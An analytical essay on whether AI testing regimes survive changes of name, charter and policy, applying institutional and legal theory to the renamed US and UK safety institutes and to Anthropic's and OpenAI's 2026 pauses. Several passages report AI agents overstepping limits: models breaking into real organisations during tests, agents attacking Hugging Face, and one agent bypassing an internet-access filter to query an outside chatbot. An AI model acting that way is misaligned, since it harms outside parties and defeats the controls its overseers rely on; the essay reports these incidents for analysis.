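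People use artefacts to replace other artefacts in a similar way. Testers check a new test by running both it and the old test on older models. They look in the charter to see who has to approve the change, and in their records to see why they set a threshold where they did. Suppose an institute has ten such items and can replace any of them as long as at least six others remain to check the new one against. If it replaces one of the originals each month, it always has nine other items to work with, and after ten months none of the originals are left. A fire that destroyed all ten at once would leave it with nothing to check the new ones against. We learn very little from the ten successful replacements about whether the institute would survive the fire. It might, because the staff would remember a good deal, but its survival would then be evidence about the staff rather than the artefacts.

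Some artefacts could also be impossible to replace. If licensing chips accepted only one secret key and the keyholders lost every copy, no new key would work. Today's regime has no such lock, so premise 1 probably holds for single artefacts, but a chip designer could make it false by adding one.

### Needing a test without needing this test

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, since nothing can exist without itself. If British testing can continue without the simulated network called The Last Ones, British testing is not that network.

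However, there are two ways of needing something. Galton (2016), in *On Generically Dependent Entities*, calls them specific and generic dependence:

- A thing is specifically dependent on another if it can't exist without that very thing. A smile needs the particular face that is smiling.
- A thing is generically dependent on a kind of thing if it can't exist without something of that kind, although no particular one is necessary. A queue needs people, but an hour later it may contain none of the people who were in it before.

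The lock would make licensing depend on its particular key. Most of what a regime uses can be replaced, like the people in a queue. Pre-release testing needs some test and some computer to run it on, but it doesn't need ExploitBench or any particular data centre.

Step 3, that the regime is not its artefacts, is therefore ambiguous too. It is true if it means that the regime isn't identical to any artefact or to its current collection of artefacts. But it doesn't follow that artefacts aren't parts of the regime. The people in a queue and the cells in a body are also replaced over time, yet they are parts of the queue and the body.

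The artefacts a regime needs depend on what it does. A regime that tests whether models can break into well-defended networks needs something for them to attack. A regime that banned all training runs above a certain size could probably manage without tests of hacking ability, but it would need some way to measure compute.

Galton also distinguishes some cases that the general definition treats alike. *Pride and Prejudice* exists as long as any copy of it does. A broom needs both a stick and a brush, and extra brushes don't make up for a missing stick. A regime's documents are like the novel, so a government can protect them by making copies. The regime's equipment is more like the broom. An institute with ten excellent tests and no compute can't test anything, so an institute has to secure each kind of equipment separately.

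It can be hard to tell whether someone has replaced a text or only edited it. Galton discusses the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who held that a performance with a single wrong note is not a performance of the *Moonlight Sonata*. By that standard, OpenAI produced a new document each time it corrected the Astra system card. Hardly anyone would count documents so strictly, but under a looser standard there may be no definite point at which a company's old policy stops existing.

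### Expectations change too

The same argument works against identifying the regime with its members' expectations. Suppose developers expected two weeks of outside testing in 2024 and six weeks in 2026, and the regime continued throughout. The regime outlasted the expectation of two weeks, so it isn't that expectation. If its members can revise each of their other expectations in the same way, the regime isn't identical to them.

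A defender of the argument will reply that the regime is generically dependent on shared expectations, meaning that it needs some but not these particular ones. That is a good reply, but the regime may be generically dependent on tests and texts as well.

The original argument seems to favour expectations because it compares *replacing* artefacts with *losing* expectations. A fair comparison would look at both possibilities for both:

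| | People put something suitable in its place | People put nothing in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, texts and equipment | The regime continues | Testing stops until someone rebuilds them |
| Shared expectations and meanings | The regime continues, with different expectations | The regime ends, perhaps after a period of habit |

Members may revise their expectations because of what the regime itself has done. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* examines how an institution can set off processes that lead to its own end. It uses the term "quasi-parameters" for conditions that people can treat as fixed in the short run but that the institution slowly alters.

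The original testing game shows how this might happen. If each developer puts the chance of the other's testing at 0.8, testing is worth 2.4 and skipping is worth 2. Suppose testing works so well that there are no accidents, and customers start taking safety for granted, so the reward for mutual testing starts at 3 and falls by 0.1 a year. After four years the reward is 2.6, which makes testing worth 2.08, so both developers still test. After six years it is 2.4, which makes testing worth 1.92, so both skip. An outsider would have seen no change in their conduct for years, although the regime was being weakened by its success.

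### What a regime needs and what it consists in

Premise 4, that a regime can't outlast its members' shared expectations and meanings, has some plausibility. The *Digest*, a collection of Roman legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, fell out of use in western Europe for more than four centuries, until scholars in Italy began to teach from surviving manuscripts in the late eleventh century. Few people would say that Roman courts had been operating in the meantime, even though the text still existed.

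The premise still needs qualifying. Stotts would reject it, because on her theory what people do is enough. Habit could also keep a regime going for a while, with testers still running tests after everyone had stopped expecting anything of anyone else. Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people usually follow rules on a "more or less automatic cultural pilot" and consider their own interests only when a lot is at stake. The testers would probably run into trouble when a developer sent them a new kind of model, because somebody would have to decide what counted as testing it.

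Members also do not have to approve of the regime. They may all privately dislike a rule, as in Basu's example of caste, but Hindriks still counts it as a real social norm if each believes that the others think they ought to obey it.

Even if premise 4 is true, step 5 doesn't follow. A regime can't continue if its members have no oxygen, but it doesn't consist in oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, taken from Kit Fine. If sets exist, then whenever Socrates exists, so does the set whose only member is Socrates. He can't exist without the set, but belonging to it isn't part of what makes him Socrates.

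A necessary thing can also be only part of the whole. Galton points out that a man can't exist without carbon atoms, though carbon alone isn't enough to make one. Expectations might likewise be a necessary part of a regime, with practices, texts and tests making up the rest.

Adding that a regime consists in whatever it can't lose wouldn't rescue the argument, because it would make oxygen part of the regime. A better repair starts from what makes one thing the replacement of another. A file on a government server becomes the new charter only because staff, ministers and developers treat it as the charter. If two new benchmarks compete to succeed an old one, nothing in their code determines which of them wins. Members' expectations and meanings therefore explain which artefacts belong to the regime, which the artefacts can't explain by themselves.

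The repaired argument gives expectations and meanings a special role, but it doesn't show that artefacts are dispensable. A body's organisation determines which new cells belong to it, but the body couldn't exist without cells. Similarly, members could agree fully on what counts as a test and still learn nothing about a model if they had no computer to run it on.

### Four criteria of sameness

We have not yet said what makes a regime that "continues" the same regime as before. There are at least four ways to decide.

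Krasner counts new rules and procedures as a change *within* a regime, and new principles or norms as a change *of* regime. He says that a regime has merely weakened if its components no longer fit together or its members increasingly act against them. His example is the protection of diplomats. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken this regime, but their secrecy suggests that they aren't challenging the norm itself. The groups that seized American diplomats with the approval of Iran's government challenged the norm openly.

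It can be difficult to tell whether a regime has changed its rules or become a different regime. In the 1970s the members of GATT, the trade agreement, allowed special treatment for poorer countries, although equal treatment was one of its basic norms. Richer countries called this a temporary exception and, at American insistence, added the idea that countries would "graduate" to the ordinary rules as they developed. Representatives of poorer countries thought the same new rules showed that redistribution was replacing equal treatment as the basic norm. If governments exempted small AI developers from testing, people could disagree in the same way about whether this was a concession until the companies grew or the end of testing as a norm.

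**Legal continuity.** The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought that each legal rule gets its validity from a higher one. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, he wrote that this chain stops at a basic norm, which people presuppose when they treat the constitution's makers, or the custom behind it, as having had the authority to create law. A new law belongs to the old legal order if its makers followed that order's procedures. A successful revolution breaks the chain, even if the new rulers re-enact every old law word for word. Courts in Pakistan, Uganda and Southern Rhodesia relied on Kelsen's theory when considering how revolutions had affected their law.

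In 1944 an English court convicted a woman under the Witchcraft Act of 1735. Hart used the case to ask why the Act was still law when everyone who had passed it was long dead. He answered that officials still accepted a rule giving authority to Parliament, whoever sat in it. Legal continuity therefore depends partly on what present officials accept, but it covers only part of the AI safety regime, since most pre-release testing is voluntary.

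Stotts compares institutions to persons, whose earlier and later stages belong together because they are causally connected. The US National Science Foundation in 2025 is the same institution as in 1962 because its present staff copy behaviour that goes back to the staff of 1962. It would still be the same institution if some of them had also learned their office methods from another institution in 1997, because its present would have far more links to its own past than to the other institution's. If the links were equal in number, two institutions would have merged. Stotts also allows an institution to end up producing completely different results from those it started with.

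Hindriks doesn't offer a criterion for when an institution remains the same one, but we can build one from his account of what makes an institution exist and how stable it is. Roughly, an institution exists in a population if enough people expect others to believe in a rule, and the rule or its sanctions make them more inclined to follow it. It would then remain the same institution for as long as the same rule motivates the same population. Hindriks uses "resilience" for how stable the resulting behaviour is. Two testing programmes can therefore both persist for years even if one is so much less resilient that it would collapse at the first bad rumour.

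Legal continuity and copied behaviour both connect a regime to its past through a series of steps, and many small steps can add up to a large change. A norm requiring developers to give testers every model could become one letting them choose which models to share, if any, with each change made lawfully and each new employee copying the last. By both criteria, it would still be the same regime.

Krasner's criterion and the one drawn from Hindriks are based on content, so we can use them to tell that something important has changed, but it is hard to say when. Galton stresses that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Biologists have trouble with this when classifying the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull, which are linked by a series of populations. Neighbouring populations can interbreed but those at the two ends can't, so the ability to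 interbreed doesn't divide the gulls neatly into species. Likewise, if we call a norm the same after every small revision, we have to call it the same after twenty. Otherwise we have to pick one small revision as the point where the regime changed.

### Three invented cases

In this thought experiment, a government's testing institute gets a new name, charter, tests and servers overnight. The same 100 people still come to work, and the same five developers still send them models and fix the flaws the staff find.

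On Krasner's criterion, this is the same regime with new rules, provided that everyone still thinks outsiders should examine a model before release. It is also the same regime on Stotts's theory, because the staff bring their ways of working with them. The legal answer depends on whether the minister had the power to adopt the new charter. If so, the institute continues. If not, the old charter is still in force, and the new one that the staff follow on Monday has no legal authority.

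On Hindriks's account, the institution also continues, but only because we have assumed that the developers carry on. Whether real developers would carry on depends on how resilient the regime was. Suppose the sudden change makes each developer in the testing game 10 percentage points less confident that its rival will test. Testing is the better choice only if that confidence is above 67%. Developers that started at 95% fall to 85% and keep testing. Those that started at 70% fall to 60% and stop, although the two groups looked the same on Sunday.

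The institute keeps its name, charter, tests and servers. Its staff still test each new model and publish a report, but no developer or minister expects anyone to act on it.

This could happen without any dramatic decision. *How institutions decay* (Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek, 2025) argues that psychological and cultural processes can make institutions decay even if their formal structures stay the same.

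On Stotts's theory, the institute is still the same institution because its staff keep copying what they and their predecessors did. It may now produce little except reassurance, but she allows that an institution's results can change.

Legally it is the same institute too, though Kelsen and Hart would treat a neglected duty in its charter differently. Suppose the charter requires developers to answer the institute's findings, and for years none of them does. Kelsen thought that a rule has to be "efficacious" to be valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains this as being generally followed by the people the rule applies to. Burazin's *Efficacy as a Condition of Validity in Kelsen’s General Theory of Norms* considers how this condition affects when a rule stops being valid. On Kelsen's view, the developers' duty might lapse. Hart thought that a single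 neglected rule stays valid unless the legal system has a rule that ends its validity. A minister could then revive the duty after decades, much as prosecutors revived the Witchcraft Act.

For Krasner and Hindriks, the answer depends on what people have stopped expecting. Developers might predict that everyone will ignore the findings but still believe that others think developers ought to take them seriously. They would then make excuses, or at least feel some pressure to respond. Krasner would call this a weakened regime and Hindriks a weak institution. If developers no longer believe even that, the norm has gone and the regime has ended on both criteria, even though the staff would still have jobs.

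**An exact copy abroad.** Another country's government obtains identical copies of the institute's texts, tests and servers and puts them in a new building.

If a regime were its texts, it would now exist in two places, as a novel does when someone prints a second copy. Galton notes that bodies are different, because they depend on matter but don't have copies. A regime seems more like a body in this respect, because the old regime doesn't also exist in the new building under any of the four criteria.

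The copied laws have no force until the other country's lawmakers adopt them, and then they belong to that country's legal order. In 1926 Turkey adopted the Swiss civil code with few changes, but this didn't make Turkish courts part of the Swiss legal system. For both Krasner and Hindriks, there is no regime or institution in the new country until people there have expectations of one another. If developers there later adopt the same norms, Krasner could say that the original regime has spread, since his regimes can include many countries. Hindriks ties each institution to a population, so he would probably count two institutions with the same rule.

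On Stotts's theory, the building contains only tools so far. But suppose the government hires people and they learn their work from the original staff's manuals. Their behaviour would then have more links to the original institute than to any other. So would the behaviour of the people still working at the original institute, and the two groups can't both be the one institute that existed before. Stotts explains what happens when two institutions merge, but not when one splits. The natural answer is that the new one is an offshoot, but she would need to add to her theory to get that answer.

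The verdicts are:

| Criterion | Everything replaced overnight | Everything kept, findings ignored | Exact copy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasner: principles and norms | Same regime, new rules | Weakened, or ended if nobody thinks the findings ought to matter | No regime until people there share the norms |
| Kelsen and Hart: legal continuity | Same, if someone with the power to do so adopted the charter | Same, though for Kelsen a neglected duty may lapse | No legal force until lawmakers there adopt the texts |
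| Stotts: copied behaviour | Same | Same | Only tools, until people learn the work; then perhaps an offshoot |
| Hindriks: a rule that still motivates | Same | Weak, or ended if nobody thinks others believe in the rule | None yet; later, a separate institution |

The criteria mostly give the same result for the first and third cases. People can replace all of a regime's artefacts without ending it, and they can copy all of them without creating one elsewhere. This supports the claim that a regime is not its artefacts, although we assumed in the first case that suitable replacements were ready on Monday morning.

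These criteria give different results for the ignored institute, largely because they measure different things. Legal continuity and copied behaviour show whether the organisation has survived, and it clearly has, since it can still sign contracts and train new testers. Krasner's norms and Hindriks's motivating rule show whether the regime it served has survived. Either of these two is better suited to judging whether testing still protects anybody.

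The organisation's survival is still useful. If a minister delayed a single release because of the institute's findings, developers might start to take its next report seriously, and experienced staff would be there to write it. A government that had let the institute close would have to hire and train people first. So would the government with the copied equipment, although it would have the manuals.

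## Renamed safety institutes and rewritten company policies

In practice, governments and companies make changes gradually. They change a name one year and a director the next, often while changing their minds about the purpose of the work. America's testing office is the example that has changed the most.

### The American office under three names

The office began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes its original job as assessing risks, publishing safety benchmarks and running a consortium of companies and researchers. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested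 two American models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings.

The National reports that the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The institute survived because it was still part of NIST and the Commerce Department still paid for it.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The office would help industry write voluntary standards, and would also test models for dangers to national security and look for back doors in foreign systems. NIST describes Lutnick as having "re-established"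 the institute, which suggests more than a change of name but less than the creation of a new body.

Nearly a year later, in April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the office's director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the resignation was confirmed on 20 July. The office has had only an acting director since.

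The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from May. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that they covered joint research and testing before and after release. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the White House soon told the office to take the announcement down while officials finished a new executive order on AI. The report doesn't suggest that anyone cancelled the agreements.

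In June, after Trump had signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the office to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The office still released one on 17 July, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged this Chinese model about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

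Part of the change in what the public could learn may have come before the order to stop. Under its second name, the office had already been publishing assessments of Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek. Its clearest examples of published results about American models are the joint tests of 2024, from before Trump took office. This makes it less certain that officials objected only to publishing results about American models.

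The third name came from a second executive order, in which Trump directed federal agencies at the end of September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By 12 October the office was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order applied the new term to the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, but gave officials 60 days to work on a new definition. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly the same as those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

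The office's mission changed with the first renaming but hardly at all with the second. Soon after the second, though, there was a change in who directs the office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information, describes a plan to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the office.

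The latest account is an Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two unnamed former officials said the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Their account is weaker evidence than a published order would be. It fits the plan Reuters described, but neither story establishes that the office has legally left the Commerce Department.

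### Still testing, with less influence

The testing has been the most durable part. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported, citing two people familiar with the office, that it was continuing the testing and research it had done since the Biden administration. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models, was still head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had maintained the relationships they began with the office under Biden, though they had renegotiated their agreements to suit Lutnick's directions.

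The office was much less successful at influencing decisions. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The American government therefore has the power to hold up a model, although its testers do not. The office seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer concluded that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders.

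This is better than the invented institute whose findings everybody ignored, because somebody in government was at least prepared to act. But it could still teach developers to lobby instead of fixing flaws. Suppose a developer has to choose between fixing the flaws that testers found and lobbying the president's advisers. Fixing the flaws raises its chance of approval by 30 percentage points if the advisers read the findings, and by nothing if they don't. Lobbying raises it by 10 points either way. If the advisers read the findings with probability r, fixing the flaws raises the chance of approval by 30r points on average, so it is the better choice only when r is above 1/3. After the decisions on Mythos and Fable, a developer could reasonably put r below 1/3, however good the testers' work was.

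Moving the officials to the White House might raise r. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for bringing the office's leaders closer to where decisions are made. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could give the office more prominence and money. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the office's findings to please the industry. Both groups could be right, since an adviser can become more influential by becoming less independent. The public would then have less reason to trust the findings the office released.

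Developers have defended the office. OpenAI talked to administration officials about preserving the office's power and publicly asked for it to have more resources. OpenAI may accept the norm that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own model. But a company that cared only about its release dates would also prefer a skilled, friendly tester with no power to stop a release. The likely alternative was testing led by security officials, who might be readier to slow one.

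Congress could make the office harder to sideline. In late June a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the office's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million. A more ambitious draft bill would authorise $100 million. A legal basis would protect the office from a secretary who wanted to close it, but the president's advisers could still ignore its reports.

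### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, nearly four months before the American office dropped "Safety" from its name. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. As in Washington, the institute's mission narrowed along with its name change, but the two bodies fared very differently over the following year.

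| | American office | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
| Published work in 2026 | Assessments of Chinese models; guidance for developers | Results on American and Chinese models; testing tools; an account of its own security incident |
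| Influence | Marginal in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 | Advises other agencies and contributes to regulation |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The British budget in the table is an estimate from two ratios. The Associated Press put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, and Transformer put British funding at almost six times the American. The ratios are compatible because they use different American totals. The Associated Press counted only the regular $10 million, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer also counted half of a two-year loan, for a total of $15 million, which implies just under $90 million.

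AISI has continued to publish results about the leading American models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, The Decoder reported. The model succeeded 71.4% of the time on the hardest level, slightly ahead of an early version of Mythos. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American office. The American office may have reported flaws privately, but outsiders can't tell.

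In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its own tests. It had been comparing one of its simulated networks with a new one by running seven models on both, for a total of 122 runs. Such comparisons let testers carry a threshold over from an old test to its successor. UK AISI said the runs had taken place on isolated virtual machines. It published a technical report and a summary, and promised to share more as its investigation continued.

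AISI published an account of its own failure. This is better evidence that its staff think they owe the public an explanation than publishing only successes would be, since an institute might do that for the publicity. But AISI may also have expected the story to come out anyway, because the people affected could have told it themselves.

AISI's influence depends partly on individuals. In July Transformer pointed out that Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and that its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Two months later Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair and that the prime minister would get a new adviser in due course. AISI published its results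 on Zero Energy in December, so its testing and publication evidently continued after she stepped back. It is harder to say whether AISI kept its access to the prime minister.

The comparison gives little evidence that dropping "safety" from a name does much harm by itself. Both governments dropped the word, but only one then stopped its testers from publishing most of their assessments. However, Britain also has a different budget and political system, and no leading developers to offend, so we can't attribute AISI's better record to any one of these differences.

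### The network and the consortium

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes connects testing bodies in several countries. Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, announced its launch at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Both the network and its American member have dropped the words "safety" and "institute" from their names.

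Its members have kept meeting under the new name. They have published a list of good practices and open questions in measuring AI, and in July 2026 AISI reported on another meeting in Seoul. This work is useful and doesn't require governments to agree on how much danger is acceptable. Two institutes can use the same method to measure a model's hacking ability even if only one of their governments would ban the model.

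Measuring things the same way is also a fairly modest form of cooperation. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, an opinion piece from the same month, argues that many bodies work on AI safety but have too few mechanisms for working together. Its proposals include common standards for reporting incidents. Such standards would have been useful that summer, when two companies and a government institute had to explain what their agents had done.

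Cooperation between the American and British offices has been more concrete. The American office joined AISI in testing Claude and o1 under its first name, and in assessing Kimi K3, a Chinese model, under its second. NIST and AISI both published notices of the Kimi K3 assessment. The two governments apparently didn't have to agree about access to American models to work together on a Chinese one, since during part of 2026 the US government was also asking developers not to share new models with AISI before release.

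NIST's consortium, which began as an offshoot of the American institute, dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that it had grown to about 280 members. Existing members didn't have to apply again, but NIST would ask them to sign an amendment accepting the changes, which makes the consortium's legal continuity unusually easy to trace. Its members' work is much harder to follow because NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements.

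### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and more capable models need stronger safeguards. Its conditions for holding back have changed a good deal:

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | When it might not |
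|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its models outgrew its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | When it couldn't meet the required safeguards and temporary measures weren't enough | Another developer passed the same threshold without comparable safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | It lacked a significant lead over its competitors |

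The exception in Anthropic's policy has grown with each version. In 2023 it required something close to a global emergency. In 2024 one careless rival could be enough, though Anthropic said it would then admit the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. By 2026 the exception covered any close race, which is normal in the industry.

A company can also weaken a pledge to pause without rewording it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that its safeguards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It still promised to hold back if it couldn't meet the standard, but the standard was now easier to meet.

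Anthropic defended the 2026 version by arguing that if a careful developer stopped by itself, less careful ones would set the pace. The careful developer would then be like the one in the testing game who tests alone and gets nothing for it. The argument has some force, but accepting it removes the pledge where it would matter most. Suppose that Anthropic builds 100 models, half of them with a comfortable lead and half in a close race. Its safeguards are inadequate for 10% of the first group and, because it is in a hurry, for 30% of the second. The old pledge would cover all 20 inadequately protected models, while a pledge that applied only when Anthropic had a lead would cover five of them.

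Version 3.0 put more weight on explanation, committing Anthropic to publish roadmaps for improving its safeguards and reports on the risks of its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) stressed what the company had given up, and the title is fair. But Anthropic still took on a duty to explain itself. On Kratochwil and Ruggie's view of norms, a company that publishes its reasons for going ahead allows others to accept or condemn them.

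### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their training that summer, within six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error).

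OpenAI's August slowdown followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs bypassed a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India linked this wider pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases of agents probing American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

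Until February, Anthropic had a pledge to pause, but it never announced a pause in training under it. It paused in August, when it no longer had such a pledge. OpenAI also paused, and it still had a written commitment to halt development at the Critical level in some circumstances. The two companies had quite different written policies but behaved similarly after similar incidents, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than the policies. A surviving norm could explain this, but so could several other things.

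The simplest explanation is security. If agents keep escaping from a training environment, a sensible company will stop using it until it is repaired. A pause made for this reason should cover the dangerous systems and end when the repairs do. Anthropic's pause fits this pattern very well. OpenAI's fits less well, because it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer than the two-week stop, and in September it paused far more than the run in which the agent had escaped. But if the company didn't know how many other runs had the same weakness, a broad pause could still have been a repair.

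Legal risk probably mattered too. California can fine a developer that violates its own published framework, which gave OpenAI a reason to interpret its commitment cautiously. Anthropic had less reason for caution because it had withdrawn its pledge and could no longer violate it. But both companies' agents had broken into other people's computers, which can have legal consequences whatever a safety policy contains.

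Public opinion had also become harder to ignore. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety more important than having the most advanced models. It also reports that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share sale. The sale could have pushed Anthropic toward more caution or less, because a company about to ask the public for money has an interest both in looking careful and in not falling behind.

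If a norm was influencing companies, we would expect a company to hold back even without a leak or scandal to respond to. The best candidate is Anthropic's later six-week postponement of new training, though outsiders have only the company's word that it was unrelated to any incident.

Security needs therefore seem enough to explain most of the summer's pauses, and there is little evidence that the companies felt obliged to pause. There is better evidence of a norm of disclosing one's own incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published accounts of what their own agents had done to outsiders, even though AISI, a British government institute, has very different legal duties and commercial interests from the two American companies. The American office has since issued guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents in training and testing, so a written rule may be following the practice.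 The norm is still weak. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible, and the European Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

### Four criteria, four cases

The criteria of sameness look at norms, legal continuity, copied behaviour and rules that still motivate people. They give these results for the real cases:

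| | American office | British institute | International network | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasner: principles and norms | Outside testing survives; the aim has changed | Same norms, narrower scope | Shared methods survive; the aim is vaguer | Weakened, or changed if the duty to pause was a norm |
| Kelsen and Hart: legal continuity | Same, under the commerce secretary | Same | Little law to go by | Same, since Anthropic may amend its own policy |
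| Stotts: copied behaviour | Same | Same | Probably the same | No known earlier pause to copy |
| Hindriks: a rule that still motivates | Yes for developers, doubtful for the president's advisers | Yes | Unclear | Unclear, since other motives could explain the pauses |

The criteria agree about Britain, where the institute covers a narrower subject but does much the same work. They disagree most about the American office. Its staff kept testing and its department kept the authority to run it, so it meets the criteria of copied behaviour and legal continuity. Krasner's criterion is harder to apply. Lutnick presented the first renaming as a rejection of the old approach to regulation, and if a regime's principles include beliefs about what is right, he changed one. But the office's duties before and after the renaming both reflect the belief that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack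 or make a biological weapon.

The change is also hard to describe as a simple retreat, because an administration that had promised to stop limiting innovators was blocking and delaying models a year later. The Biden administration never did either. The American part of the regime became more willing to compel companies, while its expert testers lost influence over when it did so.

If the three officials do move, the criteria could give even more divergent answers. Suppose they take the testing work and several colleagues to the White House, while the Commerce Department keeps an office with the old title and a website. The office would still be the one in the Commerce Department by the standard of legal continuity, but by Stotts's standard it would be wherever people were carrying on the work they had learned there. A developer would probably submit a new model to the people who had moved.

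Legal continuity is nearly useless for judging Anthropic, because the company can amend its own policy and even a rewrite that abolished every safeguard would pass. Copied behaviour doesn't help much either, because outsiders know of no earlier pause under the pledge that staff could have learned from. Krasner's question, whether the underlying norm changed, is the most useful one here. Anthropic abandoned the norm for close races if it was that a developer must not build what it can't make safe, but kept it if it was only that a developer should take precautions and explain them. Haggard and Simmons would object that the second norm is so loose that almost any policy change would be consistent with it.

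### Changes that came together

None of these cases isolates the effect of a single change. In the American case, the name, leaders, governing texts and political aims all changed within two years, sometimes in the same month. Much of the account also comes from unnamed officials, some of whom had lost an argument with the people they described.

Between April and July 2026, the office lost two directors and was told to stop publishing. By then its name had been the same for at least ten months, and the next renaming was still to come, so the change of name can't have been the immediate cause of these events. It may have been an early sign of the political aims that caused them.

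Mythos also appeared in those months, and its hacking abilities made model testing a concern of national security officials. They might have taken control of the testing under any president, whatever the office was called. Or the administration might have wanted control from the start and found a good reason in Mythos. In either case, the result would be a quieter office that reports to the White House. But if the danger seemed to recede, only officials who cared mainly about it would have much reason to let the office publish again.

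Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its agents' break-ins began by April, and it paused in the summer. Here too, nobody can test whether the pause would have been longer under the old pledge. OpenAI is the closest comparison, but the two companies were watching each other, so one may have paused partly because the other had.
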